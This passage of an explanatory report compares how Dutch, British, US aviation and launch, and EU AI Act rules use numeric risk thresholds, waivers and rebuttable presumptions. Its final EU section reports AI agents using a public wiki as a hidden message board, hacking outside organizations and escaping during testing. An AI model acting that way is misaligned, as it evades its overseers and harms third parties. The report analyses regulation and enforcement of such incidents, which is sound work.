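Old zoning plans were a bigger loophole. The limit bound public authorities when they made certain decisions, and did not directly bind companies or builders. If an outdated plan already allowed homes inside the contour, the municipality could not refuse a building permit application that met the other requirements. One survey found that in 85% of the municipalities studied, about half the plans were outdated. The government promised to fix this in later legislation.

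Residents and companies could ask the Council of State, the highest Dutch court for planning disputes, to annul a zoning plan. A plan that allowed new homes inside the contour was unlawful however useful the homes would be, unless an exception applied. For group risk, an opponent could only argue that the authority had not properly justified its decision. The 2013 review found little information on how the individual limit had affected particular plans and permits, so it is unclear how often it led to annulments.

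A binding limit can also give the impression that everything on the permitted side is safe. Bevi's drafters declined to set a looser binding limit for less vulnerable buildings because they worried that authorities might treat compliance with it as sufficient. People interviewed for the 2013 review saw a similar problem with the main limit. If developers build right up to the contour, more people live close to the plant, even though every decision complies.

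### What the 2024 act changed

The Environment and Planning Act replaced Bevi in January 2024. The new rules keep a binding limit on individual risk. Omgevingsweb, a Dutch site on planning law, explains that they replace the orientation value and its duty to give reasons with "attention areas". These are zones where people indoors may not be adequately protected from an accident unless the authority requires extra measures. A municipal policy in Gemeenteblad (2026) lists separate areas for fires, explosions and toxic clouds.

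The change shifts attention from how often an accident might kill many people to where its effects could reach and how to protect people there. An accident's reach is easier to map and to translate into building requirements, such as fire-resistant walls, but focusing on it gives officials less reason to ask whether the total chance of a disaster is too high. After 20 years, the Dutch had kept the binding number and moved away from the advisory one.

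### British figures without legal force

HSE's tolerability figures are 1 in 1,000 a year for workers, 1 in 10,000 for the public and 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. The framework behind them comes from a 1992 document on nuclear power, and HSE later extended the framework to other industries. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* applies it to major-hazard sites, such as refineries and chemical plants, where the ALARP duty is still the binding requirement.

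HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management* describes its ALARP documents as advice to its own staff on what to expect from companies, particularly where a disaster is possible or good practice does not yet exist. Companies nevertheless widely use HSE's figures to decide whether their own risks are acceptable. Safety consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues criticize this use in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*. Advisory figures can therefore be used well beyond their original purpose, without the standard method of calculation that accompanied the Dutch limit.

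The difference between guidance and a binding limit also affects proposals to build homes near an existing plant. In Britain, the local planning authority consults the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) but can lawfully reject its advice. A Dutch municipality could not use the benefits of new housing to justify exceeding the individual risk limit.

### The nuclear regulator's levels and objectives

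Britain's nuclear safety regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), turned HSE's framework into more detailed figures. Its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014) sets two figures for most types of risk. New facilities should at least meet the upper figure, the Basic Safety Level. Inspectors need not ask for further improvements once a risk is below the much lower figure, the Basic Safety Objective, but the ALARP duty still applies to the operator.

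Most of these figures have no legal force, but two Basic Safety Levels are also legal limits on radiation doses. Doses in the table are in millisieverts (1 mSv is 100 millirem). The accident figures come from ONR's 2026 draft, which renames the lower figure.

| What ONR measures | Upper figure per year | Lower figure per year | Is the upper figure a legal limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose to an employee who works with radiation | 20 mSv | 1 mSv | Yes |
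| Dose to another employee on the site | 2 mSv | 0.1 mSv | No |
| Dose to a person off the site | 1 mSv | 0.02 mSv | Yes |
| A person's risk of death from accidents | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | No |
| Chance of accidents killing 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | No |

When an older facility exceeds an upper risk figure, what happens next depends partly on whether that figure is a legal limit. If it is, the operator must restore compliance and inspectors should consider enforcement. Otherwise, the facility may keep operating, but only if the operator can show that no reasonably practicable improvement is available in the short term. Inspectors should then look for a plan to reduce the risk as soon as possible, and consider a shutdown.

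A facility's owner can measure the doses its workers receive in normal operation but has to use a model to estimate the probability of an accident. The two binding levels are both for measurable doses. For the model-based figures, ONR warns inspectors not to be drawn into arguments about adjusting a calculation slightly to meet a target, because the adjustment does not make an unsafe situation safe. Such arguments are harder to avoid under a binding limit, because a small change in the estimate can decide whether a project is legal. The Dutch ministry dealt with this by prescribing the calculation.

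The terminology has gradually weakened. Risktec's *The new safety assessment principles*, an article by a consultancy, says that a revision in the 2000s renamed Basic Safety Limits as Basic Safety Levels and made all the criteria targets, except those that were legal limits. ONR's consultation draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), replaces the Basic Safety Objectives with "regulatory focus levels", which "should not be viewed as targets or objectives", and presents this as clarifying the purpose of the figures. ONR consulted on the draft from July to September and expected to publish the final version in December, according to its *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

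The revision comes amid political pressure to make nuclear regulation cheaper and faster. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025) reported that people saw the British system as "unnecessarily slow, inefficient, and costly". The UK government has since promised, in a policy paper, to cut back regulatory guidance that goes beyond companies' legal duties. Regulators can revise advisory figures without new legislation, which makes wrong figures easier to correct but also exposes the figures to political pressure.

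### Comparing the two systems

The Dutch limit for homes, one in a million, is nominally 100 times stricter than the British upper limit for the public, but the actual difference is even larger because the two figures measure different things. The Dutch figure applies to a hypothetical person who never leaves the spot. *Understanding risk tolerance criteria* (2012), a paper by the safety consultancy Primatech, points out that this is the highest risk anyone could face there, not the risk that people actually experience. A resident who spends half the day elsewhere faces about half the calculated risk.

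British residents do not necessarily face risks 100 times higher, because ALARP usually requires companies to go well below the upper figure. Dutch authorities could not normally allow a new home where the risk was above one in a million, while British regulators stop asking for improvements at roughly that level. Dutch permit rules also required companies to take reasonable measures, so the Netherlands did not rely on the limit alone.

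For accidents that kill 50 or more people, the Dutch formula gives 1 in 2.5 million a year (0.001/2,500), 500 times lower than HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000. Neither figure was binding, and a Dutch authority could accept a higher risk if it gave reasons.

The Dutch system was more consistent on individual risk because the same limit and calculation applied throughout the country. British results depend more on the regulator's judgment and the cost of improvements at each site. The Dutch government had to pay for part of the clean-up, while British companies have to justify their safety measures case by case. Dutch officials still had discretion, but they used it mainly when granting exceptions, classifying buildings and assessing group risk, whereas British regulators use theirs in almost every decision.

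A binding limit gives objectors a stronger case in court, because they only have to show that a plan exceeds it. In Britain, exceeding an advisory figure is not in itself unlawful, so an objector or regulator has to argue about what was reasonably practicable. These conclusions follow from how the two systems work, and no count of court cases is available to test them.

The evidence on safety itself is even weaker. Blekemolen and colleagues found that the Dutch government did not monitor the results of its policy. It had no list of all the sites that needed cleaning up, and changes in the calculation method made it impossible to tell whether group risk had risen or fallen. In 2008 the environment ministry concluded that the limits needed no revision, partly because no large accident had shown them to be too lenient.

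A few years without a disaster provide very little evidence about risks this small. Suppose 500 plants each had a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of an accident killing at least 10 people. The country would average one such accident every 200 years. If the true risk were ten times higher, it would average one every 20 years. Even then, there would be about an 82% chance of no such accident in the four years between the decree and the ministry's review. Any claim that the binding limit made Dutch residents safer than British ones therefore rests mostly on expert judgment about plants and risk models rather than accident records.

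## How do aviation and space-launch rules combine fixed numbers with exemptions?

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates both airliners and commercial rockets in the United States. For airliners, the binding rule describes acceptable risk in words, and the well-known figure of one in a billion per flight-hour comes from advisory guidance. For rockets, the regulation itself contains the numbers. The FAA can exempt companies from either rule. In 2016, after repeatedly waiving its limit on the public risk from rockets, it loosened the limit. It had good evidence that the old limit was hindering launches, but much weaker evidence that the new one was safe.

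### A rule in words and a number in guidance

Section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations covers the equipment and systems of large airplanes. It requires any failure that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the airplane, to be "extremely improbable" and not to result from a single fault. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which last revised the section, defines an extremely improbable failure without using a number, as one that nobody expects to occur during the entire operational life of all airplanes of a given type.

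The numbers are in an advisory circular, FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which has no force of law.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Binding wording | Advisory figure per flight-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Significantly reduced safety margins, possibly injuries | Remote | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people | Extremely remote | About 1 in 10 million or less |
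| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths | Extremely improbable | About 1 in a billion or less |

The figure for catastrophic failures came from a rough calculation. According to Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, airliners in the 1970s had about four accidents per million flight-hours, and faulty systems might account for a tenth of them. Regulators wanted to improve on that, so they set a target of one accident per 10 million flight-hours for all systems combined. Dividing that target among an assumed 100 possible catastrophic failures gives one per billion flight-hours for each.

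For a very successful airplane model, the binding definition can be stricter than the advisory figure of one in a billion per hour. A fleet of 5,000 airplanes, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, would log 375 million hours. A failure with exactly the advisory probability would have about a 31% chance of happening at least once in that time, so it would be hard to call it unexpected.

### How a manufacturer shows compliance

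A manufacturer first lists the ways each function of the airplane could fail and classifies each failure by its effects. For catastrophic failures, it must show that no single fault could cause them and that the combinations of faults that could are extremely improbable. Engineers often use a fault tree, a diagram of how individual faults combine. For instance, if two independent faults have probabilities of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, the chance of both is 1 in a billion. Ground tests, flight tests and simulators supply further evidence where needed.

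The FAA generally considers a purely quantitative analysis insufficient because its inputs are uncertain, so the manufacturer must also justify its data and assumptions. Meeting the advisory figure of one in a billion provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance. But the agency may accept a result up to three times higher, since the figure only indicates an order of magnitude.

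Manufacturers may also propose other methods. The first version of the circular, FAA's *System Design Analysis* (1982), described its methods as "acceptable means, but not the only means". The FAA has flexibility too, and can demand more evidence if it learns that following the circular would not produce a compliant design.

The ban on single faults protects against optimistic reliability estimates by requiring designers to assume that any one component can fail during a flight. The FAA also exempts some hazards from the probability test because nobody can calculate a meaningful figure for them. For example, evacuations happen in too many circumstances, so the agency instead requires specific design features or reliability tests for some emergency equipment.

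### What the 2024 rule changed

The 2024 rule dealt mainly with latent failures, which nobody notices when they occur. An average can hide the danger they pose. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a backup valve has already failed unnoticed, the main valve fails once per million flight-hours, and losing both is catastrophic. The average risk of catastrophe is one in a billion per flight-hour, which meets the advisory figure, but on an airplane whose backup has already failed, the risk is one in a million.

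The new rule limits this risk where two failures are enough for a catastrophe and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show three things:

- Adding further protection is impractical.
- Once one hidden failure has occurred, the remaining chance of catastrophe is still "remote".
- The probabilities of the hidden failures that could combine with each active failure add up to no more than 1 in 1,000.

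Part of the airliner rule therefore contains a binding number. The FAA had originally proposed applying a limit of 1 in 1,000 more broadly, to every significant latent failure. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that this limit would apply no matter how many other things had to go wrong before the airplane was in danger. European rules also had no such limit. The agency moved the number to the circular and kept a duty to eliminate latent failures where practical, or otherwise to minimize how long they stay hidden. Like ALARP, that duty depends on what is practical.

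Garmin and the aircraft manufacturer Bombardier also wanted the FAA to put its definitions of severity and probability in guidance, where it could change them more easily. The agency refused. Older rules show the risk of leaving such terms undefined. In two of them, "extremely remote" means what the FAA now calls "extremely improbable", which is about 100 times stricter than today's "extremely remote".

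### Exceptions for the Boeing 737 MAX

When a design does not fit its rules, the FAA can find that the design is equally safe or write special conditions for a novel feature. It can also grant an exemption if the company shows that the exemption would be in the public interest and would not reduce safety.

Case-by-case decisions can later become general rules. For more than 20 years, the FAA used special conditions for flight-control systems that affect the forces on an airplane's structure. In 2024 it wrote much of the content of those conditions into its regulations, after concluding that they had provided satisfactory safety.

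The 737 MAX shows that the rules applied to a failure depend on how it is first classified. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Boeing's safety assessment had rated unintended activation of the flight-control software involved in both crashes as less than catastrophic, so neither the strictest probability standard nor the ban on single faults applied.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. From late December 2022, the act barred the FAA from certifying a new airliner model unless its crew-alerting system distinguished warnings, cautions and advisories and helped pilots decide what to deal with first. The 737's older cockpit did not meet this standard. As the deadline approached, the FAA had not yet certified two MAX models, the 737-7 and 737-10.

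Because the deadline was in a statute, Boeing needed Congress to change it. The company argued that mixing two alerting systems in one airplane family would itself create risk. In late December 2022 Congress exempted airplanes whose certification applications predated the 2020 act, but it attached conditions. All MAX airplanes would need an additional source of data on the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. Airlines would have three years from the 737-10's certification to modify the airplanes they already operated.

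The exception exempted two new models from a broad requirement. It also brought specific improvements to airplanes already in service, which the original deadline would not have affected. Whether it reduced safety overall depends on how much a modern alerting system would have helped 737 pilots.

Boeing separately asked the FAA for a temporary exemption for the 737-7's engine anti-ice system. Using the system for more than about five minutes in dry air could overheat the engine inlet, which might then break apart and damage the fuselage. Boeing wanted until mid-2026 to develop a permanent fix and proposed relying on pilots to switch the system off in time. MAX models already in service had the same flaw, and their pilots were following the same instruction.

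In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737-9 in flight. The accident had nothing to do with the anti-ice system, but it drew attention to Boeing's request for an exemption. Senator Tammy Duckworth urged the FAA to reject the request, and public scrutiny led Boeing to withdraw it later that month, before the agency had to decide whether the company met the legal test.

### Binding numbers for rockets

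A rocket operator may start a launch only if the risk to the public is within the limits in section 450.101 (eCFR, *Safety criteria*). For collective risk, the expected number of casualties, meaning deaths or serious injuries, must not exceed 0.0001 per launch. The risk to any one member of the public must not exceed one in a million per launch. The same limits apply separately to reentries.

To calculate expected casualties, the operator multiplies the probability of each possible accident by the average number of casualties it would cause, then adds the results. Suppose a rocket has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking up over a populated area, with an average of 0.05 casualties, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a toxic release, with an average of 0.3. The total is 0.00005 + 0.00003 = 0.00008, or 0.8 in 10,000, so the launch may proceed.

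Under this measure, a 1 in 10,000 chance of one casualty counts the same as a 1 in 10 million chance of 1,000 casualties. The Dutch orientation value gave extra weight to large accidents, while the FAA addresses them with an additional requirement. An operator must either be able to abort the flight, prove that its vehicle is sufficiently reliable, or show that any reasonably foreseeable type of failure would cause no more than 0.001 expected casualties. That last limit applies to the casualties expected once the failure has happened, so an operator cannot meet it by showing that the failure is unlikely.

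A limit per launch does not cap the total risk per year. If a site hosted 100 launches a year and the same neighbor faced the maximum allowed risk each time, that person's yearly risk would be about 1 in 10,000, which is HSE's upper limit for the public. The regulation also sets a limit for individual risk that is ten times higher for people who work near the launch site but are not involved in the launch.

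### From waivers to a new limit

The collective limit used to be stricter. When the FAA began to regulate launches, it adopted the US Air Force's limit of 30 expected casualties per million launches. The limit applied separately to debris, toxic releases and distant blast effects, so the combined risk could reach 90 per million. In 2010, after more than 5,000 launches, the Air Force replaced the separate limits with a combined limit of 100 per million, according to the FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016). NASA adopted the same figure that year. The FAA kept the old limit, which some of NASA's planned commercial flights to the International Space Station could not meet.

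The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has used waivers to allow launches that did not meet its fixed limits. Federal law lets it waive a launch requirement if doing so is in the public interest and does not jeopardize public safety. In 2014 it authorized a risk of up to 218 in a million for a test flight of NASA's Orion capsule, more than seven times the limit for a single hazard. It later concluded that this figure had wrongly included risks the limit did not cover. FAA's *Waiver of Acceptable Risk Restriction for Launch* (2016) addressed two petitions from SpaceX. A few months later, FAA's *Waivers of Ship Protection Probability of Impact Requirement* (2016) gave the company relief from a separate limit on the chance of debris hitting ships.

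In July 2016 the FAA replaced the three separate limits with a combined one of 1 in 10,000, or 100 in a million. It also decided to express results to one significant figure, so a calculated risk of 149 in a million rounds down to 100 in a million and complies. For a launch whose risk comes entirely from debris, the highest permitted risk rose from 30 to 149 in a million, almost fivefold.

The FAA justified the rounding by the uncertainty in its estimates. Even after 227 launches of the Delta II rocket, equally valid methods put its chance of failure anywhere from under 2% to over 4%. For a new rocket with two flights and no failures, the prescribed method gives a 28% chance of failure, but there is about a 20% chance that the true figure is at least twice as high. Expected casualties rise in proportion to the chance of failure, so the agency saw no meaningful difference between 100 and 149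 in a million.

ACTA, a company that analyzes launch risk, called the difference "real and significant" and said it would let commercial operators exceed Air Force and NASA practice by 50%. It suggested a limit of 9 in 100,000, which would allow no more than 95 in a million with rounding. The FAA replied that this would imply more precision than the estimates support, although 9 in 100,000 also has one significant figure. Uncertainty in the estimates justified avoiding false precision, but it did not require the agency to round in the operators' favor.

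### Erosion or correction?

Judging by the numbers, the limit appears to have weakened over time. The agency granted exceptions to it, then raised it so that fewer launches would need them. The agency estimated that the change would save industry and government $8.3 million to $16.7 million in waiver costs. ACTA argued that a small number of successful launches under waivers was statistically irrelevant.

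The longer government record, though perfect, is also compatible with both the old limit and the new one. If 5,000 launches had each carried an expected 0.0001 casualties (1 in 10,000), the expected total would have been half a casualty. Assuming that accidents injure one person at a time, the chance of no casualties would have been about 61%.

The FAA recognized this problem when Orbital Sciences, a rocket manufacturer, asked it to relax the limit on individual risk. The agency replied that one would expect a few thousand launches without a casualty at a risk of one in a million, and it left the limit unchanged. For the collective limit, it cited the judgment of the Air Force and NASA, along with a statute that limits its regulation of launches to what is necessary to protect the public. It denied relying on the success of past launches.

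There is also a good case that the change corrected a flawed rule. Under the old limits, a launch with three hazards of 29 in a million each was legal, while one with a single hazard of 31 in a million was not, even though the first was almost three times as dangerous. A combined limit fixed this. Blue Origin, another rocket company, argued for a higher limit on different grounds, saying that companies cannot tell what the real limit is when an agency's practice differs from its published number.

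Blue Origin wanted a limit of 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit the FAA chose. Orbital Sciences suggested basing the limit on the highest risk from any past US launch, which could have let any exceptional approval raise the limit for all later launches. The FAA rejected both ideas on the grounds that a general limit should be lower than the risk that may be acceptable in unusual circumstances.

The waivers were evidence that the old rule obstructed missions the government wanted, but they could not show that a higher risk was acceptable. The agency made that value judgment openly, since it had to publish its proposal and answer objections. A company revising its own AI safety policy does not have to do either. Combining the hazards corrected the rule, but the generous rounding is better described as weakening it.

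### The revision ordered in 2025

The FAA carried the limit of 1 in 10,000 into Part 450, the launch and reentry rules that took effect in March 2021. In August 2025, Executive Order 14335 directed the Secretary of Transportation to "reevaluate, amend, or rescind" Part 450 as appropriate (Jspace News, *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules*, 2026). The FAA has responded with a series of proposals. The five it announced in October 2026 would, among other things, give operators more flexibility to show that an alternative method is equally safe (US Department of Transportation, *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Five Actions*).

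Three more proposals followed in November, with comments due by December 9. They would keep the 1 in 10,000 limit but change how operators show protection against accidents with many casualties. One would apply when a vehicle falls from orbit naturally and uncontrolled. The operator could skip calculating expected casualties after a failure if it showed that the vehicle would break up enough to make multiple casualties from a single event unlikely. The FAA considers this equally safe because the debris would scatter over a very large area. Another proposal would let operators turn off the ability to abort a flight during one phase and restore it for a later one.

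The third concerns a limit of 0.01 expected casualties when a rocket goes off course. Some applicants calculated separate figures for flights that the operator aborts and flights that continue outside their planned limits, while others calculated only one. The FAA wants a single average for each type of failure. Suppose 90% of such failures ended in an abort with 0.004 expected casualties, and 10% in an uncontrolled flight with 0.05. The average weighted by likelihood would be 0.0086, which passes, although the figure for uncontrolled flight is five times the limit. The proposal would settle the ambiguity, but the choice of calculation can affect whether a launch passes as much as the limit itself does.

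The limit itself could change next. The US Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Supercharges American Dominance in Commercial Space* announces a major overhaul of the launch rules for 2027. The FAA's *Launch Reentry License Requirements Improvement Aerospace Rulemaking Committee SpARC450 Recommendation Report*, from a committee advising the agency, recommends reviewing the risk criteria and allowing waivers for reentries that exceed the limit of 0.001 expected casualties after a failure.

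## How does the EU's rebuttable compute presumption work, and is it keeping up?

The EU's AI Act treats training compute as evidence of a model's capability, not as a limit on risk. If a developer trains a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^25 FLOP, the act presumes that the model is among the most advanced in the world. The developer must then test it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents, unless it persuades the European Commission that the model is an exception. This gives regulators an early warning with little effort. But the figure dates from 2023, and developers can now reach the same level of capability with far less compute. The Commission can change the figure without a new statute, yet it was still 10^25 in the version in force in July 2026.

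### From a compute figure to a legal status

The act puts the most advanced models in a class "with systemic risk". It defines systemic risk to include large-scale harm to public health, safety, security or fundamental rights, so the class covers more than catastrophic risk.

Under *Article 51* (European Commission, consolidated text), a general-purpose AI model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to have them if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. *Recital 111* (European Commission website), part of the act's explanatory preamble, describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations" for capabilities and the figure as an "initial threshold".

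For a typical language model, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) multiplied by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the EU's threshold of 10^25. A developer can also estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time.

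The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept any method of estimating compute that the developer believes is accurate to within 30% of the estimate. A developer that honestly estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP might therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25, just over the 10^25 threshold. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind developers.

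A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will. Companies reserve computing capacity well in advance, so the Commission, in its guidelines, expects them to estimate a model's training compute before the main training run begins. The Commission can therefore learn of a model months before anyone can measure its capabilities.

### What a developer has to prove

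*Article 52*, as the European Commission publishes it, lets a developer argue in its notification that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The burden of proof is on the developer. According to the Commission's guidelines, it can use either of two arguments:

- The model lacks high-impact capabilities. The developer should support this with actual or forecast test results, and the Commission strongly advises it to describe the model's design and training data too.
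- The model has such capabilities but still poses no systemic risk. Safeguards do not count here, because the Commission treats them as a way of managing the risk and not as proof that there is none.

Evidence for the argument about capabilities must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, so a model at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP has a better chance of rebutting the presumption than one at 5 × 10^26.

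To rebut the presumption on the basis of capabilities, a developer needs to show that its model is clearly less capable than the leading models at the time of notification, not that it is safe. As the leading models improve, this should become easier for a developer whose model has only just crossed the compute threshold.

Before rejecting the argument, the Commission must send the developer a draft decision and hear its response. The developer has to comply with all the duties in the meantime, and Article 52 sets no deadline for a decision. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end when it informs the developer. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, for instance if further training makes the model more capable.

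Outsiders cannot easily tell how often developers try to rebut the presumption. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but not developers' arguments or its decisions on them. A model whose developer successfully rebutted the presumption would be absent from the list, as would a model that never reached the compute threshold.

### Designation below the line

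The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. To do so, it must judge whether the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The criteria in Prighter's copy of *Annex XIII* include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, and the kinds of input and output the model can handle. Recital 111 adds the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use.

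The developer of a designated model can ask for reassessment after six months if it has new, detailed and objective reasons. If the Commission refuses, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. Article 52 has no similar procedure for a model that entered the class through the presumption, even if newer models later far surpass it.

Under the guidelines, companies that modify someone else's model can also become responsible for it, generally when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original was in the systemic-risk class, the Commission presumes that the modified version is too.

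| Route into the class | Who must produce the evidence | When the duties begin | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10^25 FLOP | The developer, to rebut the presumption | When the model meets the legal condition | Arguments submitted with the notification |
| Designation under Annex XIII | The Commission, to justify the designation | When the Commission informs the developer | Reassessment after at least six months |
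| Large modification of a model already in the class | The company that modified it | When the modified model meets the legal condition | Arguments submitted with the notification |

The presumption is easier to correct when it wrongly covers a model than when it misses a dangerous one. Developers have the relevant information and a strong reason to contest the presumption if they think it is wrong about their model, but they have little reason to report that a small model is unexpectedly dangerous, so the Commission has to find that out itself.

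On paper, the act partly solves this problem, because Article 52 requires notification whenever a model has high-impact capabilities, however much compute it used. But the act leaves the Commission to specify how to measure those capabilities. Until it does, the only grounds for mandatory notification under the guidelines are the compute threshold and the rule on modifications, so in practice notification depends almost entirely on compute.

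### Duties without a limit on risk

Crossing 10^25 FLOP is legal, since the number is only a trigger threshold. *Article 55* requires the developer of a model in the class to:

- evaluate it using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level
- record serious incidents and report them "without undue delay"
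- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks

Violations can cost a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million.

Unlike the FAA's launch rules, the AI Act sets no limit on how much risk may remain after mitigation. The main guidance on this is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and a developer can use the code to show that it complies with the act.

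Under the code's safety and security chapter, developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk. Every signatory must consider four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each risk, the developer defines measurable tiers based mainly on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The developer also explains why using these tiers keeps the risk acceptable, and applies a safety margin. It may proceed with the model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

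Signatories must therefore set a criterion for unacceptable risk, but they can choose what it is. Suppose one developer decides that biological risk becomes unacceptable when a model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, while another decides that it becomes unacceptable only when a model can guide a novice through designing a new one. Both criteria are measurable, but the second allows much more risk. The NRC's new reactor rules also let companies propose their own measures of risk, but the NRC must find those measures acceptable before it grants a license. The AI Act does not require the Commission to approve a developer's criteria before the developer releases a model.

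The code is more specific about who inside a company is responsible. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026; GPAI means general-purpose AI) explains that a developer must assign four roles: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Clear roles make it harder for a company to overlook its own criteria, but they don't make lax criteria stricter.

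### What the AI Office can do about weak criteria

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. The duties had already applied to new models for a year. The AI Office can demand documents, test models and order a developer to reduce risks. It can also restrict a model in the EU or have it withdrawn or recalled. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission can also fine companies for misleading answers or for refusing access to a model.

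Following the code does not guarantee that a developer complies with the act. The Commission's guidelines describe the code as a straightforward way to demonstrate compliance, but only following harmonized standards, which are a more formal kind of EU technical rule, would create a legal presumption of compliance. The AI Office can therefore still object to a signatory's acceptance criteria. It could ask why the developer considers a criterion safe, test whether the model has already passed it, and argue that the developer has failed its duty to mitigate systemic risk.

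Before the Commission orders such measures, it usually holds a "structured dialogue" with the company. Cornelißen explains that the company can offer commitments, which the Commission can then declare binding. If the company offered a stricter capability threshold and the Commission declared it binding, the company could no longer drop it freely. The AI Office could therefore make advisory thresholds binding for individual companies.

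But the office would first have to show that the existing threshold was inadequate, and the act sets no number for this. The office's case would be easier to make if the developer had broken its own criteria or could not justify them. If the threshold were merely lenient, the argument would resemble a British dispute over whether a risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), except that AI has fewer established good practices to compare against.

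Developers that do not sign the code must show in some other way that they comply. The guidelines suggest comparing their measures with the code's, and warn that these developers may receive more requests for information and access. The code therefore influences even companies that have rejected it, as HSE's optional guidance does in Britain.

The office has started with requests for documents. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent the first ones on August 24, 2026, with extra questions for developers of models in the systemic-risk class. According to Cornelißen, the requests went to more than 30 companies, mainly ones not already in informal contact with the office.

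In September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. It filed an incident report, but the Commission would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders could not judge whether OpenAI had met its duty to report without undue delay. A Commission spokesman said on September 11 that in extreme cases the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models.

By mid-October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the act covers models that escape during testing. The act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Under the guidelines, however, a model's lifecycle begins with its main training run, and the escape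 of its parameters counts as a serious incident. If the exclusion covers an escaped test model, the Commission would get early notice of the model through the compute presumption but would have no power over it during one of its most dangerous periods.

The office's capacity is another constraint. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes criticism within Europe of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

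Developers also have until August 2, 2027 to bring into compliance any models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025. The guidelines apply this grace period to a model's entire lifecycle and count a developer's later improvements as part of the same model. A company that keeps improving an old model instead of training a new one could therefore delay compliance even as the model becomes more capable.

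### Has the Commission updated the threshold?

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but the Commission largely decides for itself when a change is necessary. It would amend them through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object.

France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, as Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025 and wanted to keep the matter separate from its wider effort to simplify digital rules.

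LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note from early 2026 in which the Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year. The Commission gave lower priority to criteria for systemic risk. This order matters because a new compute figure would leave the Commission dependent on compute, while better criteria could reduce that dependence.

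As of April 2026, the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, though experts and governments had asked it to (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July, postponed other parts of the AI Act but left the 10^25 threshold in place.

Published counts of models above the threshold disagree. Tech Jacks Solutions, a website that covers AI regulation, put the number at 12 in April 2026. Its *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) then put it at more than 30. Both figures are second-hand reports of data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the compute used to train AI models. Developers are unlikely to have released that many such models in a few weeks, so the counts probably differ in their methods or in the models they cover.

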